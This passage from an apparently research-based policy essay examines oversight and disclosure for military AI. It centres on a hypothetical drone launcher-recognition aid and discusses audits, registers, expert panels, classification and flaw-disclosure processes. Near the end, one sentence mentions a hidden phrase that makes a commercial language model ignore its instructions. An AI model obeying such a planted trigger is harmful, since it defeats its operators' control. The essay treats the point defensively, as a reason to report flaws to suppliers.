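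The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act included an incident register, the Arms Control Association reported. The House proposal is similar and also lets suppliers' staff file reports. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, the House definition of an incident includes an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, or operates outside its approved limits. The text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December may differ from these drafts.

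### The inspector general's evaluation of 2024

US law gives inspectors general access to their department's records, so the Pentagon's inspector general does not have to wait for a report. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry into operational plans, intelligence and similar matters to protect national security, but the inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days.

The DoD Inspector General (2024) planned to evaluate how the Pentagon's central AI office makes policy and how it buys and develops AI. The evaluators found the policy work so far behind that they limited the evaluation to policy, and said they would consider evaluating buying and development later.

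A directive setting out the AI office's responsibilities was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, as was the department's main instruction on AI. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff. The AI office and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for it. More than 60 laws, directives and other documents still assigned duties to four organisations that had merged into the AI office in 2022. The drafts dealt with only six of these documents.

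The AI office asked the evaluators to blame the department's "siloed structure" instead of its missing plan and policy. The evaluators refused because they had no evidence that the structure was to blame. They closed one of their two recommendations after the office supplied an implementation plan, and left the other open until the office published the directive and the instruction.

The evaluators were usefully independent, but they studied documents about AI policy and did not test an AI system. Their report would not help anyone judge whether the launcher aid is safe. In its October 2026 audit, GAO came closer by asking about ten actual uses, but it relied on officials' answers.

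### The EU's non-public register

The EU AI Act excludes military systems but provides for a secure register of the police, migration and border systems on its high-risk list. Suppliers must register a system before they sell it or put it into service, and public bodies must register their use of it. Under the July 2026 amendment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027. Under the 2024 text, AI components that enter service in the EU's large migration and police databases before August 2027 do not have to comply until the end of 2030. Much of eu-LISA's traveller profiling could qualify for this later deadline.

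Only the European Commission and the national supervisors for these systems, usually data-protection authorities, may see the restricted part of the register. Its entries give the supplier's name, the system's name and purpose, the countries that have it and whether it is still in use. The Act requires less information in these entries than in the public entries for other high-risk systems. They omit the supplier's description of the data a system uses and how it works, and the summary of the user's assessment of effects on people's rights.

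That would make sense if the register were only an index. A supervisor who finds a worrying entry can demand the technical file. If a police or immigration authority developed the system itself, it keeps the file on its premises but must give the supervisor immediate access or a copy on request. Only staff with the right clearance may read the file. This could work well if each supervisor has enough cleared staff who understand the technology.

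The register has a clear advantage over section 1066 because it covers software that informs a decision about a person, even when an official makes the final choice. An equivalent register for armed forces would include the launcher aid.

### Who may see what in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of section 1066. Several bodies can see secret information about defence or intelligence, but each has a different remit.

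| Body | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Defence Committee | Evidence on the ministry's spending, management and policy, sometimes in private | Ministers decide which secrets to share |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material from MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some other bodies, including Defence Intelligence | Ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the committee can seldom examine a current operation |
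| National Audit Office | Ministry records that it reasonably needs for an audit | It examines value for money and may not question the aims of policy |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records and computer systems connected with surveillance powers | It covers a weapon's software only where those powers are involved |

If the British army bought the launcher aid, the Intelligence and Security Committee would probably not examine it unless Defence Intelligence used it too. The commissioner would have no role if the aid worked only on ordinary drone video of a battlefield. The National Audit Office could look at the error rates when judging whether the aid was worth the money, but nobody on the list has to check them before the army uses the aid.

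The prime minister can require the Intelligence and Security Committee to remove material from its reports, and influences when they are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but Parliament did not receive it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in appointing a new committee. In 2025 the committee complained that the Cabinet Office controlled its staff and money, even though the committee oversees parts of that department.

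A right to see documents is of little use to someone who does not know the documents exist. In 2022 a British official accidentally leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept the leak secret from September 2023 to July 2025, and the government did not tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about it during that time.

By law, the commissioner's office has a panel of technical advisers who explain how changes in technology affect surveillance. Other bodies could set up similar panels. One for the Defence Committee could tell members which of the launcher aid's test results to ask for.

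### The Drell panel of 1990

Congress once used cleared outside experts to investigate the safety of nuclear warheads. In 1990 the directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories told legislators they were worried about certain warheads, and the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were John Foster, who had run one of the weapons laboratories and later the Pentagon's research, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

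They could study secret designs, accident analyses and new computer simulations. In December 1990 they reported to the committee and released a public version. They found that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed, which came to light because faster computers could now simulate an accident in three dimensions. They also found that much of the stockpile lacked modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by impact or fire.

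The public version named particular weapons, including the W88 warhead on the Trident II submarine missile. The missile carries its warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate, and the W88 uses a more sensitive, conventional explosive. The panel worried that an accident during missile loading could spread plutonium, and it wanted the government to study safer designs. The Navy kept the missile's basic design, and the W88 still uses that explosive. The panel could not impose a change, but Congress and the public knew that the government had chosen to accept the risk.

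The panel was useful because it had a narrow question to answer, its members could challenge the laboratories' calculations, and their careers did not depend on the answer. A similar group for the launcher aid might include a specialist in image recognition, a former targeting officer and a statistician. They could examine the test videos in a secure room and tell the committee whether the evidence supports the claim of four wrongful strikes a year.

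However, warhead designs change slowly, whereas the aid may change every two months. Congress would therefore need a standing panel that could review the aid again after a major update. Independent members would also be harder to find. Foster had led one of the laboratories whose work he helped to judge, and many of today's experts on military AI work for companies that sell it. The committee could publish panel members' financial interests and exclude anyone the supplier had recently paid.

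### Too few specialists and too many reports

Overseers who are allowed to see secrets may still not understand them without expert help. In July 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, about a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. A senator told that the launcher aid is "99% accurate" would similarly need someone to explain that most of its boxes might still be wrong.

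Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a team of scientists and engineers, and auditors with security clearances can examine secret programmes, but these staff also cover the rest of government.

More reports can make the shortage worse, because officials have to write them and legislative staff have to read them. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act has more than 50 sections with "report", "reporting" or "briefing" in their titles, though it also repeals older reporting duties. One page with the same six figures each year would be more useful than a long description of policy. For the launcher aid, those figures could be the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong boxes that analysts accept, the number of trials, the known wrongful strikes and the date of the last full test.

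### Members who cannot repeat what they learn

An overseer who finds a problem may be unable to tell voters about it. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it publicly. Leaked documents revealed the data collection three months later.

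The US Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. Both chambers have procedures for releasing classified information in the public interest but rarely use them. In practice, a senator who learned that tired analysts accept one wrong box in ten could try to cut the aid's budget, but could not tell the public why. Colleagues without access to the briefing would have to vote without seeing the evidence.

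### Checking the department's own account

Most of these methods start with information that the department chooses and summarises. The executive may also have power over the person who checks that information. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

Auditors can reduce this dependence by choosing their own sample. Suppose the army tells Congress that fewer than one in 100 of the boxes its analysts accept are wrong. A cleared auditor could draw 299 accepted boxes at random from the logs and ask independent analysts to identify each object, using later images and other intelligence. If all 299 were launchers, the auditor could support the army's claim with 95% confidence. Three or four gas lorries would not disprove the claim, because an error rate of one in 100 would produce about three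 on average, but ten would be strong evidence against it.

This audit would take a few people a few weeks, and the videos would never leave the secure room. The army would still keep the logs, so the auditor would have to compare them with flight records to check that no missions were missing. Nobody would ever identify the objects in some of the boxes. The auditor should report how many, because an army that cannot identify the objects in a third of the boxes its analysts accepted does not know its error rate.

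## What can be published without helping an opponent

An auditor who finds a serious error in the launcher aid's logs can tell a legislative committee, but usually neither the auditor nor the committee may tell the voters who pay for the aid or the lorry drivers who travel beneath its drones. Those people know only what the army publishes. Armies often treat publication as all or nothing, partly because American rules require a whole document to be marked at the level of its most sensitive paragraph. One secret photograph makes a 40-page test report secret, even if the other pages would not help anyone hide a launcher.

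### Five layers of information

The decision becomes easier if the army sorts its information into layers and considers each one separately.

| Layer | For the launcher aid | What the public gains | What an opponent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | The limit of four wrongful strikes a year, and the tests the aid must pass | A fixed standard by which to judge the army | Almost nothing, unless a rule names a particular place or safeguard |
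| Totals | Versions approved, waivers, known wrongful strikes | Early signs that exceptions or mistakes are becoming normal | Little from yearly figures, more from monthly ones |
| Purpose and the human's role | The aid looks for launchers, an analyst checks each box and an officer decides | Knowledge that software has a part in strikes, and of who answers for them | Confirmation of what it probably assumes already |
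| Performance and failure modes | Error rates in each kind of terrain, and the confusion with gas lorries | The facts that matter most to civilians | Instructions for hiding launchers and building decoys |
| Live settings and targets | Flight areas, and the launchers found today | Very little until the operation is over | Time to move the launchers |

The army can publish most rules and thresholds, as the United States does with its limits on accidental nuclear detonation. But some rules reveal a weak point. If the army announced that it never uses the aid over towns, the opponent might park launchers in towns and put the residents in more danger. If it announced that radar must confirm every box, the opponent would know which sensor to jam. The army can instead state that a second, independent source must confirm each box, without naming the source.

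Totals are safe to publish if they cover a long enough period. Suppose the army published a monthly count of boxes, and the count fell from 2,000 to 1,200 just after the opponent repainted its launchers. The opponent would learn that the paint works. A yearly figure, released some months late, would hide that drop among many other changes.

The army can usually describe the aid's purpose publicly too, unless the opponent does not suspect that the capability exists, because the opponent may then still be leaving its launchers in the open. It will probably find out soon after strikes begin.

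Performance is the hardest layer to publish. A single overall error rate would mislead the public, because the share of correct boxes depends on how many launchers are in the area. Error rates for each kind of terrain and disguise would be much more informative, but the opponent would learn just as much from them. The army could still publish whether the aid met its limit and who checked.

### The case for secrecy

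An opponent can exploit a known failure faster than the army can repair it. Suppose the opponent has 100 launchers, and the aid finds 90% of those in the open but only 30% of those under one kind of netting. If the opponent doesn't know this and covers only ten launchers, the aid should find 84. If the opponent reads about the weakness and covers all 100, the aid should find only 30, leaving 54 more launchers able to keep firing at troops and towns. The opponent could buy the netting within days, whereas the army would have to film launchers under it, retrain the aid and test it again.

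Facts that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. A budget document might reveal that the army has 50 drones, and a maintenance contract might show that each flies 1,000 hours a year. An opponent can then calculate that, on average, fewer than six are in the air at any moment. If a job advertisement mentions the base and a photograph shows a camera that cannot see in the dark, the opponent can also work out where and when to move its launchers. Officials who approved each release separately might never notice the combined risk. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin of CNAS similarly warns that faster declassification could make such facts easier to combine.

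Publication also cannot be undone, whereas an army that withholds information can still release it later. An army that publishes its weaknesses may get nothing in return from a state that keeps its own weaknesses secret.

These are strong arguments for keeping unrepaired faults and live operations secret, but they do not justify withholding the number of waivers an army granted last year.

### What secrecy costs

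Officials classify much more than they need to. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memorandum about "dysfunction" in the Pentagon's classification procedures. According to Lawrence, Feinberg blamed them for incorrect classifications, slower innovation and a loss of public trust. An Air Force notice in August had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Wallin thinks most of the information is not especially sensitive. Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI tools that help classify information. These tools could reduce the mistakes or repeat them faster.

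Secrecy also keeps out people who might find errors. A well-documented example from civilian medicine is a commercial program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the program against their hospital's records and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Its developer had reported much better performance.

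However, Wong's team had thousands of patient records, and no army would give outsiders the equivalent. A short public statement would help outsiders less, but it would tell them what to ask about. A transport company that read about the aid could point out that lorries with long gas cylinders use a certain motorway. Outsiders can also correct an army's maps. People in Minab could have told the US military that the building on its list was a school, and an army can invite such reports without disclosing how it chooses targets.

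Allies and the army's own soldiers also need to know about faults. In 2003 an American Patriot battery killed a British crew, so Britain had an interest in how Patriot classified aircraft. Wallin notes that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners who need it. If the aid's error rates are Top Secret and its analysts have only Secret clearances, the analysts may not be allowed to know how often its boxes are wrong. Soldiers who discover an undisclosed fault in combat may stop trusting the system altogether. But the army can inform allies and soldiers through secret channels, so this is an argument for wider sharing more than for publication.

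Finally, a weakness may not stay secret for long. An opponent can shoot down a drone and test its software, as Ukrainian specialists did with the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The launcher aid does not meet that standard, because it has no key that the army could change after a capture. The army should therefore repair the fault while it is still secret.

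### A public statement for the launcher aid

With these arguments in mind, the army could publish the following half-page. All the figures are invented.

> The Army uses software that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers and marks possible ones on a screen. It cannot fire a weapon. An analyst examines every mark, a second source that does not rely on the same video must confirm it, and an officer decides whether to strike. The software sometimes marks civilian vehicles by mistake, and where launchers are rare, most of its marks are wrong. Our limit is four wrongful strikes a year across the fleet. An office that neither bought the software nor uses it tested the current version and concluded that it should stay within this limit in the conditions we have approved. No test can show how it will perform against disguises we have not seen. Military lawyers have reviewed the software.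 The programme executive officer accepted the remaining risk, and this approval expires in six months. Last year we approved five new versions, suspended use once and issued no waivers. We know of three wrongful strikes to which the software contributed and are investigating a fourth. The legislature's defence committee holds the full assessment, and we have published a fingerprint of that document so that anyone can later check that we have not altered it. The civilian harm office takes reports of possible wrongful strikes and of schools, clinics or markets that we may have missed.

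The statement omits the radar, the northern theatre and the restriction to daytime flights over open country, because the opponent could use any of these details to avoid detection. It includes the number of wrongful strikes. The opponent, the survivors and the neighbours often already know about these strikes, so secrecy would mainly keep the number from the army's own public.

The hardest decision is whether to tell gas lorry drivers that the aid mistakes their vehicles for launchers. They have the strongest claim to know, but the opponent could use the same information to set out old gas lorries as decoys. That would waste missiles and make every real gas lorry look more suspicious. The army should stop using the aid on roads that gas lorries use until it has fixed the fault. It could then tell the drivers without putting them in more danger.

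### What governments publish today

American civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. President Trump first ordered this at the end of his first term, and Congress later put it into law. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the combined list for 2025 has about 3,600 entries from roughly 40 agencies. The list leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community.

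Whether a system is publicly listed therefore depends more on who uses it than on the technology. In a review of earlier inventories, GAO found that civilian agencies had listed programs that analyse drone photographs, and others that use cameras and radar to spot activity at the border. Software much like the launcher aid could appear on the public list if a border agency used it, but the army's version would not.

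Totals in the civilian lists can also be misleading. NASA's list grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, mostly because the agency began to include research projects. In 2023 GAO reported that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined were incomplete or inaccurate, and that two included software that was not AI. In the 2025 list, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, the same wording that might have kept the launcher aid out of the 2024 national security framework. A military inventory would need clear definitions and an auditor to check them.

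Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. That total does not show how many of them recommend targets. It may also omit secret programmes, since GAO reported in 2022 that an earlier Pentagon inventory left out classified activities. Officials said at the time that later versions would correct this.

The Pentagon has allowed auditors to describe a few of its uses of AI. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects in GAO's latest audit included target recognition and counter-camouflage. An opponent can learn from this that the United States is trying to see through camouflage, but not which kinds still work. If the Pentagon can disclose the purpose of such a sensitive program, it could probably do so for many others.

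The US Department of Defense discloses little about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials would no longer answer after Directive 3000.09 was revised in 2023. One official said that reviews under the new version had begun but that the details were "not unclassified". Officially, the department said it could not comment on any particular weapon.

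That is a reason to withhold names, but not a yearly total. A very small total can still be revealing. If the number rose from zero to one just after a company announced a new drone, an opponent could guess which weapon had passed. The department could avoid this by publishing one total for several years.

Britain publishes more detail about fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers the tool's purpose, the responsible team, the human role in the decision, the data and the main risks. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and other bodies can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security. The launcher aid would almost certainly be exempt,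 but its half-page statement covers many of the items in the standard form, so the Ministry of Defence could use a shorter version of that form for its own systems.

### What states tell one another

Governments also have reasons to inform each other. If two armies use similar aids near a shared border, each may want to know that the other's software cannot start an attack on its own. Their governments can share this without revealing error rates.

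The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Endorsing states agree to ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight, and testing throughout a system's life. They also agree to announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The declaration does not define "appropriate", so a state could comply by publishing a page of general principles. Only the state's own defence personnel need access to a system's design documents. Endorsing states also hold expert meetings and share good practice, according to UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

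Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. The State Department's list had grown to 58 states by late 2024, but it did not include China or Russia.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states present at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed the joint declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*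 (2026) attributes some of the reluctance to tension between the United States and its European allies.

The text from A Coruña is not binding. Digital Pakistan's *US and China Reject AI Warfare Rules at Summit* lists risk assessments, clear command structures and training among the text's 20 principles, and Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine among its supporters. A state could keep a promise to assess risks without showing anyone the results, so other states would still have to take the assessment on trust.

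The United Nations has wider participation but asks for even less. In 2024 the General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that only 31 states replied, compared with 73 submissions from states to a similar request about autonomous weapons. In his report, Guterres encouraged states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures within their regions.

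In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject. China voted in favour, but the United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against it along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. American diplomats saw the resolution as a step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

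*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN meeting of their kind. States could describe their views and practices but did not have to submit information about any system. The Assembly's separate resolution on autonomous weapons, reproduced in *Report of the First Committee* (UN General Assembly, 2025), likewise only encourages "further exchanges" alongside the UN talks on those weapons.

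The UN's arms register is a better model for reporting totals. Since 1992, the UN has asked governments to report each year how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they import and export. Reporting is voluntary and many states skip it, but those that report use a common form. On a similar form for military AI, governments could report how many of their systems recommend targets, how many can attack without further human action, and how many have passed a legal review. The answers would be hard to verify, but a government that gave a false number would have more to explain than one that made only general promises.

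### Releasing a fault after the army has fixed it

Some information is dangerous only for a while. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, and Britain usually opens government records after 20. These periods are far too long for software that changes every two months, because outsiders could not read about version 4 of the launcher aid until decades after it had been replaced.

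The army could link the release to an event instead. For example, it might publish the confusion with gas lorries six months after version 5 fixed it. Testers would first have to check that the fault was completely gone, because retraining can reduce an error without removing it. The army would also have to check whether an ally still used version 4. Any other products the supplier had trained on the same videos might have the same fault.

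Britain has released information about a serious failure in much less than 20 years. In 2004, the year after the accident, it published the findings of its inquiry into the lost Tornado, disclosing that the classification rules of Patriot, which was still in service, were too broad. The findings explained two deaths to allied aircrew and the public without giving an opponent everything it would need to imitate a friendly aircraft.

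Delayed release can easily become permanent secrecy if the people who made a mistake can keep extending the delay. Each time the army wants an extension, it should have to give its reason to an official outside the programme and set a new release date.

### How the United States decides about software flaws

American agencies have a formal procedure for a similar decision. When an agency finds an unknown flaw in commercial software, it can tell the manufacturer, which can repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on opponents. The White House published the rules for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017.

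The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participating agencies within one business day. Those agencies then have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work. A board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely an opponent is to find the flaw, what damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The board includes the departments of commerce, the treasury and homeland security as well as the military and the intelligence agencies. Its members try to agree, and vote if they cannot. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer normally hears within seven business days. They reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

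Secrecy can harm the side that keeps the secret. The NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years when someone stole its tool and, in 2017, published it online. Microsoft had released a fix shortly before the tool was published, but many computers did not yet have it. Within weeks, criminals and hostile states were using the flaw, and the WannaCry attack forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

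The comparison with the launcher aid is imperfect. Telling Microsoft about a flaw leads to a repair that protects millions of users, but only the army and its supplier can repair the launcher aid, so telling the public about its weakness fixes nothing. The comparison is closer when the army uses a commercial language model. Hospitals and banks may be using the same model, so the supplier needs to know quickly if the army's testers find a hidden phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions.

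An army could still copy the decision process. A board for military AI faults might include testers, lawyers, officers who use the system and people who investigate civilian deaths. It would consider whether the opponent probably knows about the fault already, how soon the supplier can fix it, and who could protect themselves if they knew. It could choose to tell the supplier, allies, aid organisations or everyone, and would review each fault it kept secret every few months instead of every year. Without such a board, the decision usually falls to the unit that owns the system, which has the most to lose from embarrassment.

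The board should also publish its totals. The US government reported that it had disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept secret. Without the second number, outsiders cannot judge how strongly the process favours disclosure.

### A fingerprint for a secret assessment

An army can also prove later that it has not rewritten a secret assessment if it publishes a short code computed from the original file. A cryptographic hash function can compute such a code from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 letters and digits. Anyone who runs the same file through the function gets the same code, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. No known method can recover the file from the code or produce a second file with the same code.

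The army would calculate the assessment's code, or fingerprint, when it approved the launcher aid, and publish the code that day. If a strike killed a lorry driver a year later, an investigator with security clearance could run the stored assessment through the same function. A matching code would prove that the file had not changed since approval, so the army could not have added a warning about gas lorries after the strike to make its engineers look careful, or deleted one to make the accident look unforeseeable.

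A short or predictable file needs extra protection. Suppose an opponent knows everything on a standard form except the two error rates, each given to a tenth of a percentage point. There are about a million combinations, and a laptop could calculate the fingerprints for all of them in seconds and see which one matched. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and keeping that number secret until it releases the file. It could also make a separate fingerprint for each chapter, so that it can later release the chapter on training without the one on decoys.

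A dishonest army could prepare one favourable assessment and one unfavourable one, publish both fingerprints and later reveal whichever assessment suited it. Armies should therefore publish a numbered list with exactly one fingerprint for each approved version, and give every file to a security-cleared auditor on the same day. The auditor must also read the files, because a fingerprint shows only that a document is unchanged. A published fingerprint of BAE Systems' Nimrod safety case would have matched the document even though the aircraft had no fire protection in the compartment.
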